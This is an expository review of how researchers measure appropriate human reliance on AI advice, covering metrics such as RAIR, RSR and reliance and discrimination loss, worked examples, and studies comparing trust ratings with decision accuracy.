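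Tal and Wansink's *Blinded with science* (2014) found that adding a seemingly trivial chart made people more likely to believe that a drug worked, presumably because charts look scientific. Dragicevic and Jansen could not reproduce this finding in four replications, described in Aviz's *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2017). Their results suggest that the chart helped people understand how well the drug worked, so it may have been useful information rather than decoration that only raised trust.

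Explanations from language models may also be informative, even if they argue for only one side. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and each group had 25 people.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
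|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the model's reasoning made people much more likely to accept right answers and no more likely to accept wrong ones. These figures don't really support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Perhaps the reasoning was less convincing when it led to a wrong answer. But the groups were small, and people don't always read reasoning so critically. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people mainly trusted the model when they agreed with its answer, even if its reasoning was flawed.

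A clear display is evidence that an AI tool is sound only if sound tools have clear displays more often than flawed ones do. Suppose 50 of 100 tools are sound, and 40 of the sound tools and 10 of the flawed ones have clear displays. Then 80 per cent of the tools with clear displays are sound, and a buyer has good reason to prefer them. If new design software gives every tool a clear display, that share falls to 50 per cent, and a buyer who still expects 80 per cent will trust them 30 percentage points too much.

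Something similar may already have happened with written explanations. A language model can write fluently in support of a wrong answer, and longer answers can make people more confident even when those answers are no more accurate.

Clarity also misleads people when it comes from leaving out important information. Wall and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated charts of Covid forecasts and predicted how deaths would change over the next two weeks. People most trusted charts that showed a single forecast or one shaded confidence interval, and often said this was because they were clearer. But these charts led to the worst predictions. People also didn't adjust their trust in proportion when the researchers relabelled the same 95 per cent interval as 25, 50 or 99 per cent. A trust scale that counts clarity towards trust, as Pandey's and Wang's do, could score these charts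 higher than more informative ones.

However, both trust and the accuracy of people's predictions rose as the researchers added more forecasts to a chart, until they levelled off at between six and nine forecasts.

Even when clear presentation is a sign of careful work, it only helps people choose between systems, not decide which of a system's outputs to trust. Ruth, the loan officer who accepted all 100 recommendations, might reasonably have preferred her system to a rival because its display was clearer, but the display would have looked just as clear on the 20 applications the system got wrong.

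## How appropriate reliance is measured from decisions

Ruth accepted all 100 of her system's recommendations, including 20 wrong ones. Her record does not show how many of those 20 applications she would have got wrong without the AI. If she had already reached the same wrong decision on 15 of them, the AI misled her on only five. To measure this, researchers need to know people's decisions both before and after they see the advice.

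### Answering before and after the advice

In most experiments on appropriate reliance, the user answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then keeps or changes the first answer. Psychologists developed this protocol, called the judge-advisor system, to study how people take advice from one another. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, chose between two predictions about that person, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to identify the features the AI had highlighted, as a check that they had read it. Finally, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again.

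Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, explain why the answer a person gives before seeing the AI's advice matters. Someone whose final answer matches the AI's correct answer may have recognised good advice, or may already have had that answer. Wrong final answers are ambiguous in the same way. A doctor who abandons a correct cancer diagnosis because of an AI's advice has made a different mistake from a doctor who would have missed the cancer anyway.

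But answering first also changes the task. People may stick to an answer they have committed to, and they have already thought about the problem before the advice arrives. Schemmer's team suspect that this made their participants less willing to take good advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, add that many real decisions include no independent first answer, so they study a one-step protocol in which people see the task and the advice together. Researchers using this protocol can try to estimate the missing first answers from people who did the same task without AI, but this shows what a typical person would have answered rather than what a particular participant was thinking.

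### Eight possible outcomes

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments published between 2020 and 2025 and found three ways of classifying these combinations, which they call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
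|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
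| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Ten of the studies take the traditional view, which uses only the advice and the final answer. It is simple and works with a one-step protocol. Its weakness is that it counts the first row of the table, where the user was wrong from the start and the AI agreed, as over-reliance, although the advice changed nothing.

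Another ten take the appropriateness view, which comes from Schemmer and colleagues. They leave out the four combinations in which the user's first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. If the AI only confirms what the user already thinks, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or on their own judgment. If the user and the AI agree on a wrong answer but the user ends up with the right one, it is hard to call that reliance.

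The four remaining combinations give two scores. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people accept right advice after starting with a wrong answer:

RAIR = wrong first answers corrected by following right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often people stand by a right answer when the AI contradicts it:

RSR = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

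RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while someone who always ignores it has the reverse. Reporting only one score can make blind acceptance or blind rejection look like good judgement. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

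The two scores are most informative together. In a yes/no task, 1 − RSR is the rate at which people give up right answers for wrong advice, so

RAIR + RSR − 1 = rate of following right advice − rate of following wrong advice

If people cannot tell right advice from wrong and follow 30 per cent of it at random, RAIR is 0.3, RSR is 0.7, and the difference between RAIR and 1 − RSR, the rate at which they follow wrong advice, is zero.

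This matters for Schemmer's own experiment, in which 200 people judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. The AI was right on 86 per cent of reviews in general, but the team chose 16 reviews of which it got half right. Half the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before advice | 55.50% | 53.85% |
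| Accuracy after advice | 53.94% | 56.30% |
| RAIR | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| RSR | 71.87% | 69.45% |

The group without explanations followed 29.6 per cent of the right advice that contradicted them and 28.1 per cent of the wrong advice, so they mostly ignored the AI whether it was right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless take this group's high RSR (72 per cent) as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Explanations widened the gap between these rates from about 1.5 points to about 8, mainly because people followed more of the right advice (p = 0.05). The wider gap is still small, but it is better evidence than the RSR that people could tell right advice from wrong.

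Each participant's scores are also based on very few decisions. The AI was right on eight reviews, and people were initially wrong on a little under half of the reviews, so a typical person's RAIR depends on about four reviews. Changing one answer would move it by about 25 points. Averages over 100 people can still be fairly precise, but comparing one person's trust rating with that person's RAIR would require a much longer test.

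The dominance view, used in the other two studies, comes from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023). It covers all eight combinations and classes each as beneficial if the final answer is right and detrimental if it is wrong. It aims to measure how strongly the AI influences people's judgement, for better or worse. Cabitza's team call the harmful influence automation bias and the helpful influence algorithm appreciation, and they illustrate their methods with four medical case studies. In their terms, a doctor who corrects a mistake thanks to the AI shows "beneficial over-reliance", whereas Schemmer's team would call the same decision correct AI reliance.

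Measures of influence can reveal differences that agreement rates miss. *Under what influence* (Cabitza, 2026) found that AI influenced decisions about X-rays most. In decisions about MRI scans, doctors tended to keep their first judgement, which undermined the AI's potential benefit.

### Two users who follow the AI equally often

An invented example shows how much the choice of metric matters. Users E and F answer the same 100 yes/no questions with the same AI. Before they see the AI's answers, both are right on the same 60 questions, and the AI is right on 80. The AI agrees with them on 60 questions, and they keep those answers. On the other 40, they have to decide whether to keep their own answer or switch to the AI's.

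| Before the advice | Questions | E follows the AI | F follows the AI | E ends up right | F ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | No disagreement | No disagreement | 50 | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 22 | 30 | 22 | 30 |
| Only the user right | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 10 | No disagreement | No disagreement | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 72 | 88 |

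Both follow the AI in 80 per cent of disagreements, but F ends up with 16 more right answers. This is because F rejects the AI only when it is wrong, while E rejects it only when it is right. Someone who trusted fluent explanations could behave like E if the AI's mistakes happened to come with its most fluent explanations.

The next table applies the most common metrics in Raees and Papangelis's review to these two users, with over-reliance and under-reliance calculated according to the traditional view.

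| Metric | How to calculate it | Studies (of 22) | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right final answers / all answers | 16 | 72% | 88% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong final answers / cases with wrong advice | 13 | 100% | 60% |
| RAIR | Wrong first answers corrected / those that met right advice | 10 | 73% | 100% |
| RSR | Right first answers kept / those that met wrong advice | 9 | 0% | 80% |
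| Under-reliance | Wrong final answers / cases with right advice | 8 | 10% | 0% |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's / all answers | 8 | 92% | 92% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer / disagreements | 7 or 8 | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final answers / disagreements | 5 | 55% | 95% |

(The review's text and its appendix give different counts for the switch fraction.)

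The agreement and switch fractions cannot separate E from F, because neither depends on whether the advice was right. Raees and Papangelis accept them as measures of reliance but not of appropriate reliance. A trust score that tracked only how often people follow the AI would have the same limitation. In Schemmer's experiment, higher trust was associated with following more right advice and more wrong advice.

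Over-reliance is the most popular of the metrics meant to capture appropriateness, but its value depends heavily on the definition, so two studies could report very different rates for people who behaved identically. F's traditional score is 60 per cent, but ten of F's 12 errors after wrong advice were on questions where F had already chosen the same wrong answer. If a researcher counts only the two right answers that F gave up, and divides by the ten occasions when F could have given one up, over-reliance falls to 20 per cent. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides by all 40 disagreements instead, which gives 5 per cent.

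Nine of the 22 studies also measured people's self-reported trust in the system, so trust can't be compared with behaviour in the other 13. Most participants were crowdworkers or other laypeople, and most studies looked at one-off interactions, so they provide little evidence of how someone's reliance changes over months of using a system at work.

### Accuracy and overriding

Accuracy separates E from F and is the outcome most people care about, but it can rise even when people get no better at judging advice. E and F were right on only 60 questions before they saw the AI's answers, and would have been right on 80 if they had accepted every AI answer.

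*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as making the right final decision. By that definition, explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and by 3.8 in another. However, people overrode 37.7 per cent of wrong advice when it came with explanations and 40.0 per cent when it did not, and the difference was not significant. The paper therefore warns against treating the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

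Schoeffer and colleagues work out how accuracy depends on the amount and the quality of reliance. In a yes/no task, overriding wrong advice gains a right answer and overriding right advice loses one, so

final accuracy = AI accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides

E and F each override the AI eight times in 100 questions. F's overrides are all correct, which raises the score from the AI's 80 to 88, while E's are all wrong, which lowers it to 72. These are the highest and lowest scores possible with eight overrides of this AI.

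The range of possible final accuracy widens as people override the AI more often. In Schoeffer and colleagues' example, the AI is right 70 per cent of the time and the user follows 70 per cent of its advice. Final accuracy could then be anything from 40 to 100 per cent, so even someone whose level of reliance matches the AI's accuracy can do worse than a coin toss.

Schemmer's team reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for cases in which a person with AI does better than either would alone. The same arithmetic can be used to check this. To do better than the AI, people must make more correct overrides than wrong ones. F shows appropriate reliance, since 88 is higher than both 60 and 80, but E does not. In the hotel experiment, neither group was significantly more accurate with the AI than without it.

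Schoeffer and colleagues propose scoring the quality of someone's reliance by where their accuracy falls between the worst and best possible for their level of reliance. E would score 0 and F would score 1. Schoeffer and colleagues applied the score to an experiment by Liu and colleagues that compared static and interactive explanations, in which the AI was right 67.4 per cent of the time on average.

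| | Static explanations | Interactive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | 85.9% | 87.9% |
| Correct overrides | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Wrong overrides | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| Final accuracy | 61.5% | 60.7% |
| Quality of reliance | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Participants would have been right more often if they had accepted all the AI's advice. With static explanations, they overrode 14.1 per cent of the advice, including 4.1 percentage points of correct overrides. Overriding the same amount at random would have produced slightly more correct overrides, about 4.6 points. Because participants followed the AI more often than it was right, a researcher who looked only at how much they relied on it might have advised them to override more.

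For people who follow the AI at least as often as it is right, overriding it at random gives a quality score of 1 minus the AI's accuracy, which is about 0.33 here, not 0.5. Schoeffer and colleagues say that the score is independent of AI accuracy and so allows comparisons between studies, but its chance level depends on that accuracy. A score of 0.4 would be better than chance with this AI and worse than chance with one that is right 55 per cent of the time.

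Luck can also distort the results of short experiments. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on seven of ten questions, someone who accepts seven of its answers at random has an 18 per cent chance of scoring higher than the AI. A participant who outperforms the AI over ten questions may therefore be unable to spot its mistakes.

### The objection to hindsight

All of these metrics score decisions by their outcomes. Suppose an AI has been right on 90 per cent of loan applications like the one Daniel is reviewing, and Daniel has been right on 60 per cent. He has no other information, so he should follow the AI. If he does and the AI is wrong this time, the metrics count his decision as over-reliance, even though it was the best he could make.

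Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this "outcome-graded" reliance. They contrast it with "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the user or the AI could be expected to do better before anyone knew the answer. They object that grading by outcome can hide large differences in performance. They describe two imaginary users, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes and can always tell whether the AI is correct. Both follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, so their outcome-graded reliance is almost perfect. But after rejecting a wrong answer, they must still choose from the other 999 classes, and Avery's expected accuracy is 82 per cent while Blake's is 55 per cent.

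Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, develop the strategy-graded idea into a set of measurements. They argue that the usual definition mixes up two problems. People may misjudge how often the AI is right overall, or they may fail to tell in which cases to follow it. The first might call for better information about the AI's accuracy, and the second for more effort or a more useful explanation.

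Mixing the two problems can lead to contradictory diagnoses. E got 72 questions right with an AI that got 80 right alone, so E would have done better by always following it, which suggests under-reliance. But E also accepted all ten of the AI's wrong answers that contradicted E's own right ones. E lost more right answers this way than by rejecting eight pieces of right advice, which suggests over-reliance. Guo and colleagues point to published experiments with the same contradiction.

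They also object that the usual metrics treat all mistakes alike. If you follow an AI that is slightly less likely to be right than you are, you make a smaller error than if you follow one that is almost certainly wrong, even if both AIs turn out to be wrong.

### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo and colleagues begin with the reliance level, the probability that the user chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. E and F both have a reliance level of 32/40, or 0.8.

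The next step is to find out how much a person could gain by combining their own judgement with the AI's. Guo and colleagues imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker who chooses between the user's first answer and the AI's advice. The rational baseline, R₀, is the best score this decision-maker could expect by always choosing the user or always choosing the AI. For E and F, R₀ is 80, which comes from always choosing the AI.

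The rational benchmark, R, is the highest score the decision-maker could expect after seeing each case, the user's answer and the AI's advice. In an idealised version, they would pick the right answer in every disagreement and score 50 + 30 + 10 = 90. They could not reach 100 because both available answers are wrong on ten questions. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline, here 10 points, is the most a person and the AI could gain from working together.

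To score 90, the rational decision-maker would follow the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 0.75, and both E and F slightly over-rely at 0.8. Guo and colleagues then ask how well the rational decision-maker would do if forced to follow the AI as often as the user did. The decision-maker would follow the AI in 32 disagreements, the 30 in which it is right and two in which it is wrong, and would get a score, Rᵐ, of 88.

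If B is the score the user really achieved, the two kinds of loss are:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss is the drop in decision performance from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the drop from following it in the wrong cases.

| | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Score achieved (B) | 72 | 88 |
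| Reliance loss | (90 − 88)/10 = 0.2 | (90 − 88)/10 = 0.2 |
| Discrimination loss | (88 − 72)/10 = 1.6 | (88 − 88)/10 = 0 |

E's losses add up to 1.8 times the possible gain, and any total above 1 means the person did worse than the baseline. Persuading E to follow the AI slightly less often would recover at most 2 of the 18 lost points. The other 16 depend on which advice E follows.

Guo and colleagues measure losses in points instead of comparing reliance levels directly, because the same deviation in reliance can lose many points in one task and none in another. If the user and the AI were both guessing, for example, no reliance level would be better than any other, so someone who nominally followed the AI 40 percentage points too often would lose nothing.

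### How much a user could have known

The benchmark of 90 requires the decision-maker to know who is right in every disagreement. Real benchmarks are lower because people have imperfect information. Suppose the questions are loan decisions, and the only useful clue in a disagreement is whether the applicant is salaried or self-employed.

| Disagreements about | AI right | User right | Best choice | Right answers |
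|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 salaried applicants | 26 | 4 | Follow the AI | 26 |
| 10 self-employed applicants | 4 | 6 | Keep own answer | 6 |

Including the 50 questions on which both were right, the benchmark is now 82, so the possible improvement over the baseline is 2 points instead of 10. Someone who followed this rule would still accept four wrong recommendations and reject four right ones. An outcome-based metric would count these as eight failures, but the person could not have done better without more information. F scored 88, so F must have either noticed something besides employment status or been lucky.

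If there were no useful clues, the best policy would be to follow the AI in all 40 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level would be 1, even though the AI is wrong in a quarter of those cases. Schoeffer and colleagues would call this over-reliance, because they use that term whenever people follow a larger share of the advice than is correct. Guo's definition seems fairer to users, but Schoeffer's is easier to apply because it needs only the AI's accuracy and the share of advice people follow.

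Ruth's decision to accept all 100 recommendations was sensible if her own judgement was worse than the AI's and nothing in the applications distinguished its wrong recommendations from its right ones. But Daniel rejected 17 of the 20 wrong recommendations and only three of the 80 right ones, which is very unlikely to be luck. Unless he had information that she lacked, Ruth could have done better.

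The benchmark is hard to estimate from an experiment when every case is different, because researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right on a case they see only once. Guo and colleagues therefore approximate it with an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they assume the decision-maker could have predicted the recorded outcomes. For the lower bound, they group similar cases into clusters and find the best choice for each cluster.

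Guo's team used the upper bound for their main results, which brings back some of the hindsight that the framework is meant to remove. This makes the benchmark too high, so some of the apparent discrimination loss may be unavoidable. But they also ran the analysis with clusters and reached the same conclusions.

### What the reanalyses found

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. One group saw no explanations. The others saw explanations for the AI's first choice, its top two choices, or one or two choices depending on the case.

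In a study by Bansal's team, people working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The team suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much, since explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. In every group, the rational decision-maker did almost as well at the participants' reliance level as at the ideal one. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people see when the AI is likely to fail, instead of trying to correct their overall trust in it.

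In the second experiment, by Lai and Tan, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than people that the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. Adding human judgement could hardly have improved on the AI, so we can learn little about the participants from their failure to beat it. Telling people how accurate the AI was led to lower discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of important words, although reliance loss was similar. This is surprising because a single accuracy figure doesn't identify which predictions are wrong. Guo's team think the figure may have helped people compare the AI's chances of being right with their own.

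In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's assessment immediately, while others followed the two-step protocol, making a prediction before seeing the assessment and then revising it. Those who predicted first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss.

Schoeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues. Answering before seeing the AI's advice brought the share of advice that people followed closer to the AI's accuracy of 59.1 per cent, but final accuracy fell. In both experiments, committing to an answer first made people follow the AI less without making them better at choosing when to follow it. Two-step experiments may therefore underestimate how often people would accept wrong advice from a tool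 that shows its answer straight away.

### Answers that are not simply right or wrong

These metrics work best when people choose between a few fixed answers. When people estimate a number instead, such as a value on a chart or a sales forecast, they can settle on one between their own estimate and the AI's. Researchers then often calculate the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moves towards the AI's estimate divided by the distance between the two estimates. A person who first says 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of advice of 15/20, or 0.75.

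Like the switch fraction, this measures influence, not whether the influence was justified. If the true value is 58, moving from 40 to 55 cut the person's error from 18 to 3. If it is 42, the same move raised the error from 2 to 13. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their framework would need extending to cover such answers, because it allows only a choice between the user's recommendation and the AI's. Reliance on generated text is even harder to measure, because a user may keep one paragraph, rewrite another and delete a third, and Raees and Papangelis note that there is often no fixed right answer to score the result against.

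## Studies that compare trust ratings with correct reliance

Some studies collect both trust ratings and answers that can be marked right or wrong. These data can help researchers test whether people who report more trust follow the system more often, whether they are better at following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and whether their ratings rise and fall with the system's accuracy.

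The answers can differ. Trust ratings in Schemmer's hotel-review experiment, for example, predicted reliance but not whether it was appropriate.

### Trust and the use of automation

In 1996, Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between operators' trust in automation and how much they used it. Operators preferred to do the control task by hand when they distrusted the automation.

Later reviews found a much weaker link. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reports a similar review of studies that measured trust with a questionnaire and dependence by behaviour, such as switching the automation on or agreeing with its recommendation. The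 25 correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71 and average about 0.15. In normally distributed data, a correlation of 0.15 would mean that only about 55 per cent of people with above-average trust also depend on automation more than average.

Patton's table includes two correlations from Muir and Moray's work, 0.71 and −0.16, each based on six people. With so few people, a correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.97. The largest sample in the review, 360 people, produced correlations of 0.30 for a less automated system and 0.09 for a more automated one.

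The average also combines different behaviours. With a warning system, people can respond to an alarm, or accept that all is well when there is no alarm. In an experiment by Huegli and colleagues that Patton includes, trust correlated at −0.22 and −0.03 with responding to alarms, but at 0.20 and 0.13 with accepting the absence of one. If the two behaviours were added together, they would show almost no relationship with trust.

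Self-confidence further complicates the link between trust and reliance. In Patton's own experiments, people used automation more when they trusted it more relative to their confidence in themselves. Someone who rates an aid 7 out of 10 and their own ability 9 may well do the task by hand, while someone who rates the aid 5 and themselves 3 may use it. Trust could therefore affect use even if the two barely correlated.

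These results contrast with McGrath's vignette studies, in which trust scores strongly predicted what people said they would do. Neither kind of study shows whether people relied on the system at the right times. The invented users E and F followed their AI equally often, but F got more answers right. If F also trusted the AI more, the two users' trust ratings would not predict how often each followed it, but would still identify the user who relied on it better.

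### Why calibrated users may perform no better

Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, tested the assumption that better calibration leads to better performance. Participants worked with an aid whose reliability changed between blocks of the task, either rising through 80, 85, 90 and 95 per cent or falling in the reverse order. The calibration of their trust had little relation to their performance or to how many of the aid's failures they detected.

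This could happen when differences in calibration don't change what users should do. Suppose an aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and its users would be right 70 per cent of the time alone and have no way to spot its errors. Their best policy is to follow it every time, whether they think it is 80 per cent reliable, 90 per cent reliable or perfect.

However, a user who thinks the aid is only 60 per cent reliable should ignore it, and will lose 20 percentage points of accuracy by doing so. Miscalibration therefore matters most when it leads the user to make the wrong choice about whether to rely on the aid. Merritt's aid was always at least 80 per cent reliable, so moderate errors in calibration may have had little effect on what people did. To detect individual failures, people also needed to be able to tell the aid's correct outputs from its incorrect ones, as well as having an accurate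 idea of its overall reliability.

### Visual explanations of a leaf classifier

In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) recruited 33 staff at a US national laboratory to identify leaves using a classifier that was right about 71 per cent of the time. In some conditions, participants also saw similar leaves from the classifier's training data, arranged in a grid, a tree or a network. The leaves appeared as photographs or as circular charts of measurements such as elongation. Participants decided whether to follow each recommendation, rated how comfortable they were with that decision, and then learned whether the classifier had been right.

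Yang measured "appropriate trust" as the percentage of trials in which people followed a correct recommendation or rejected a wrong one. Explanations raised it by 0.84 standard deviations in one comparison, and photographs raised it by 1.90 standard deviations compared with the circular charts. By most definitions this is a measure of reliance. Because 20 of the 27 recommendations in each condition were correct, someone who accepted all of them without judging any would score 74 per cent.

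The comfort ratings are closer to a questionnaire measure of trust, and they were higher for the explanations that led to better decisions. Photographs raised them by 1.43 standard deviations compared with the circular charts. But participants rated their comfort with their own decision, not with the classifier, so someone who firmly distrusted the classifier and rejected its recommendation could give the highest rating.

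Yang's team also gave participants a "trust meter" from −100 to +100 that they could adjust at any time. This measure comes closer to trust in the classifier itself. The team used it to study how trust changed before and after participants learned the right answer.

### Trusted forecasts and right predictions

The Covid forecast study described earlier, *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022), is one of the clearest comparisons of trust and accuracy for charts. In the first of its three experiments, 200 people in the US saw 16 charts of forecast deaths. They rated each chart's trustworthiness from 0 to 100 and predicted whether deaths would increase, decrease or stay the same over the next two weeks. Weekly deaths then fell by 32.4 per cent, from 8,457 to 5,716, so "decrease" was the right answer.

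People gave the highest trust ratings to a chart with a single 95 per cent confidence interval. The table compares some of the other charts with it. Padilla and colleagues scored predictions from −1 for a decrease to 1 for an increase, leaving out people who were unsure. The last column shows how much closer to a decrease the average prediction was for each chart than for the one with the single interval.

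| Chart | Trust, compared with the interval chart | Shift towards the right prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One combined forecast | −10.5 | 0.00 |
| 2 forecasts | −35.9 | 0.12 |
| 4 forecasts | −25.3 | −0.05 |
| 5 forecasts | −26.4 | 0.68 |
| 9 forecasts | −19.5 | 0.54 |
| 15 forecasts | −18.6 | 0.49 |

People trusted the charts with four and five forecasts almost equally, but the chart with five led to much better predictions. Across all 16 charts, the published differences in trust and prediction correlate at about −0.2. Without the two simplest charts (the interval chart and the single combined forecast), the correlation is about 0.55. Trust ratings might therefore seem a reasonable guide to good predictions in a study that tested only charts with several forecasts, but not in one that included the two simplest charts.

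The study is limited as a test of calibration because the right answer was the same for every chart. In the second experiment, with 299 people, some charts included an especially optimistic forecast and others an especially pessimistic one. The average prediction was −0.24 with the optimistic forecast and −0.05 with the pessimistic one. Deaths fell, so the optimistic charts led to better predictions, but if deaths had risen, the pessimistic charts would have done so. To learn which kind of chart deserves more trust, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with many forecasts, some followed by a rise in deaths and some by a fall.

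People also had no separate advice to accept or reject, so a wrong prediction could come from relying completely on a misleading chart or from misreading a good one.

In a later study, *Striking a Balance* (2024), Zou, Wu and colleagues compared ways of combining several forecasts in experiments with 695 and 389 people. One design significantly improved people's predictions and left them less surprised by what happened. But no design was best on all 14 measures of judgement, which suggests that the best design depends on its purpose.

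Neither Padilla's nor Yang's team used one of the visualisation inventories, and both studies came before Pandey's five statements and Wang's four-item scale. Padilla and colleagues used a single slider and let participants decide what trust meant. The results therefore cannot show whether ratings on Pandey's credibility item, for instance, would have followed accuracy better than ratings on a clarity item.

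### Noticing errors in an AI's reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* measures reported trust separately from whether participants noticed an error and whether they agreed with the AI's answer. The 800 participants, all in the US, each saw one picture of a social situation with a short description, an AI's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Half the verdicts matched the moral judgement recorded in an existing dataset.

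Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system to make similar judgements. Trust had a correlation of 0.82 with agreement and −0.45 with reporting an error.

If agreement counts as reliance, 0.82 is far above the average of 0.15 in Patton's review. But participants answered the two questions one after the other, on the same scale, and agreeing had no consequences for them. The paper acknowledges that it did not measure reliance in tasks with real consequences. High agreement does not imply poor judgement either, since people should agree with correct verdicts.

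A breakdown by verdict gives a more favourable picture of the trust ratings than the correlations do.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, right verdict | Trust, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 4.45 | 27% | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 3.72 | 48% | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 3.10 | 82% | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 3.02 | 78% | 1.43 |

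When the reasoning was sound, average trust was about 2.5 points higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. When the verdict was right, flawed reasoning lowered trust by 0.7 to 1.4 points. The paper emphasises that people trust verdicts they agree with, but in this experiment they mostly agreed with the right ones. Moral judgements may be an unusually easy case, because people can compare the AI's verdict with their own, which a patient reading an AI's diagnosis usually can't do.

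The negative correlation between trust and reporting an error is partly a good sign, because someone who finds a real flaw should trust the AI less. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, average trust was 1.99 for those who reported an error and 3.12 for those who did not. Average trust for sound reasoning was 3.23, so people who missed the flaw trusted the AI about as much as if there had been none. About 60 per cent of people overlooked a missing step, compared with about a third for contradictions and invented details.

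However, error reports reflect more than careful reading. When the reasoning was sound, 27 per cent of people reported an error if the verdict was wrong, compared with 4 per cent if it was right. Some of the 27 per cent may have disliked the conclusion and assumed the reasoning contained a mistake.

The experiment also varied how confident the AI sounded. People reported errors 50.4 per cent of the time when the wording was hedged and 40.5 per cent when it was confident, but average trust did not differ significantly (2.56 and 2.70). A design team that compared only trust ratings would miss the effect of tone on error reporting. The percentages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. But the effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that confident wording also made real flaws harder to notice.

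### When ratings rise and fall with accuracy

On average, trust ratings rise with accuracy. In experiments that varied the reliability of automation, Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. The slower rise in dependence may have been appropriate. If users already follow a system every time because they would do worse alone, they have no reason to change what they do when its accuracy improves from 80 to 90 per cent.

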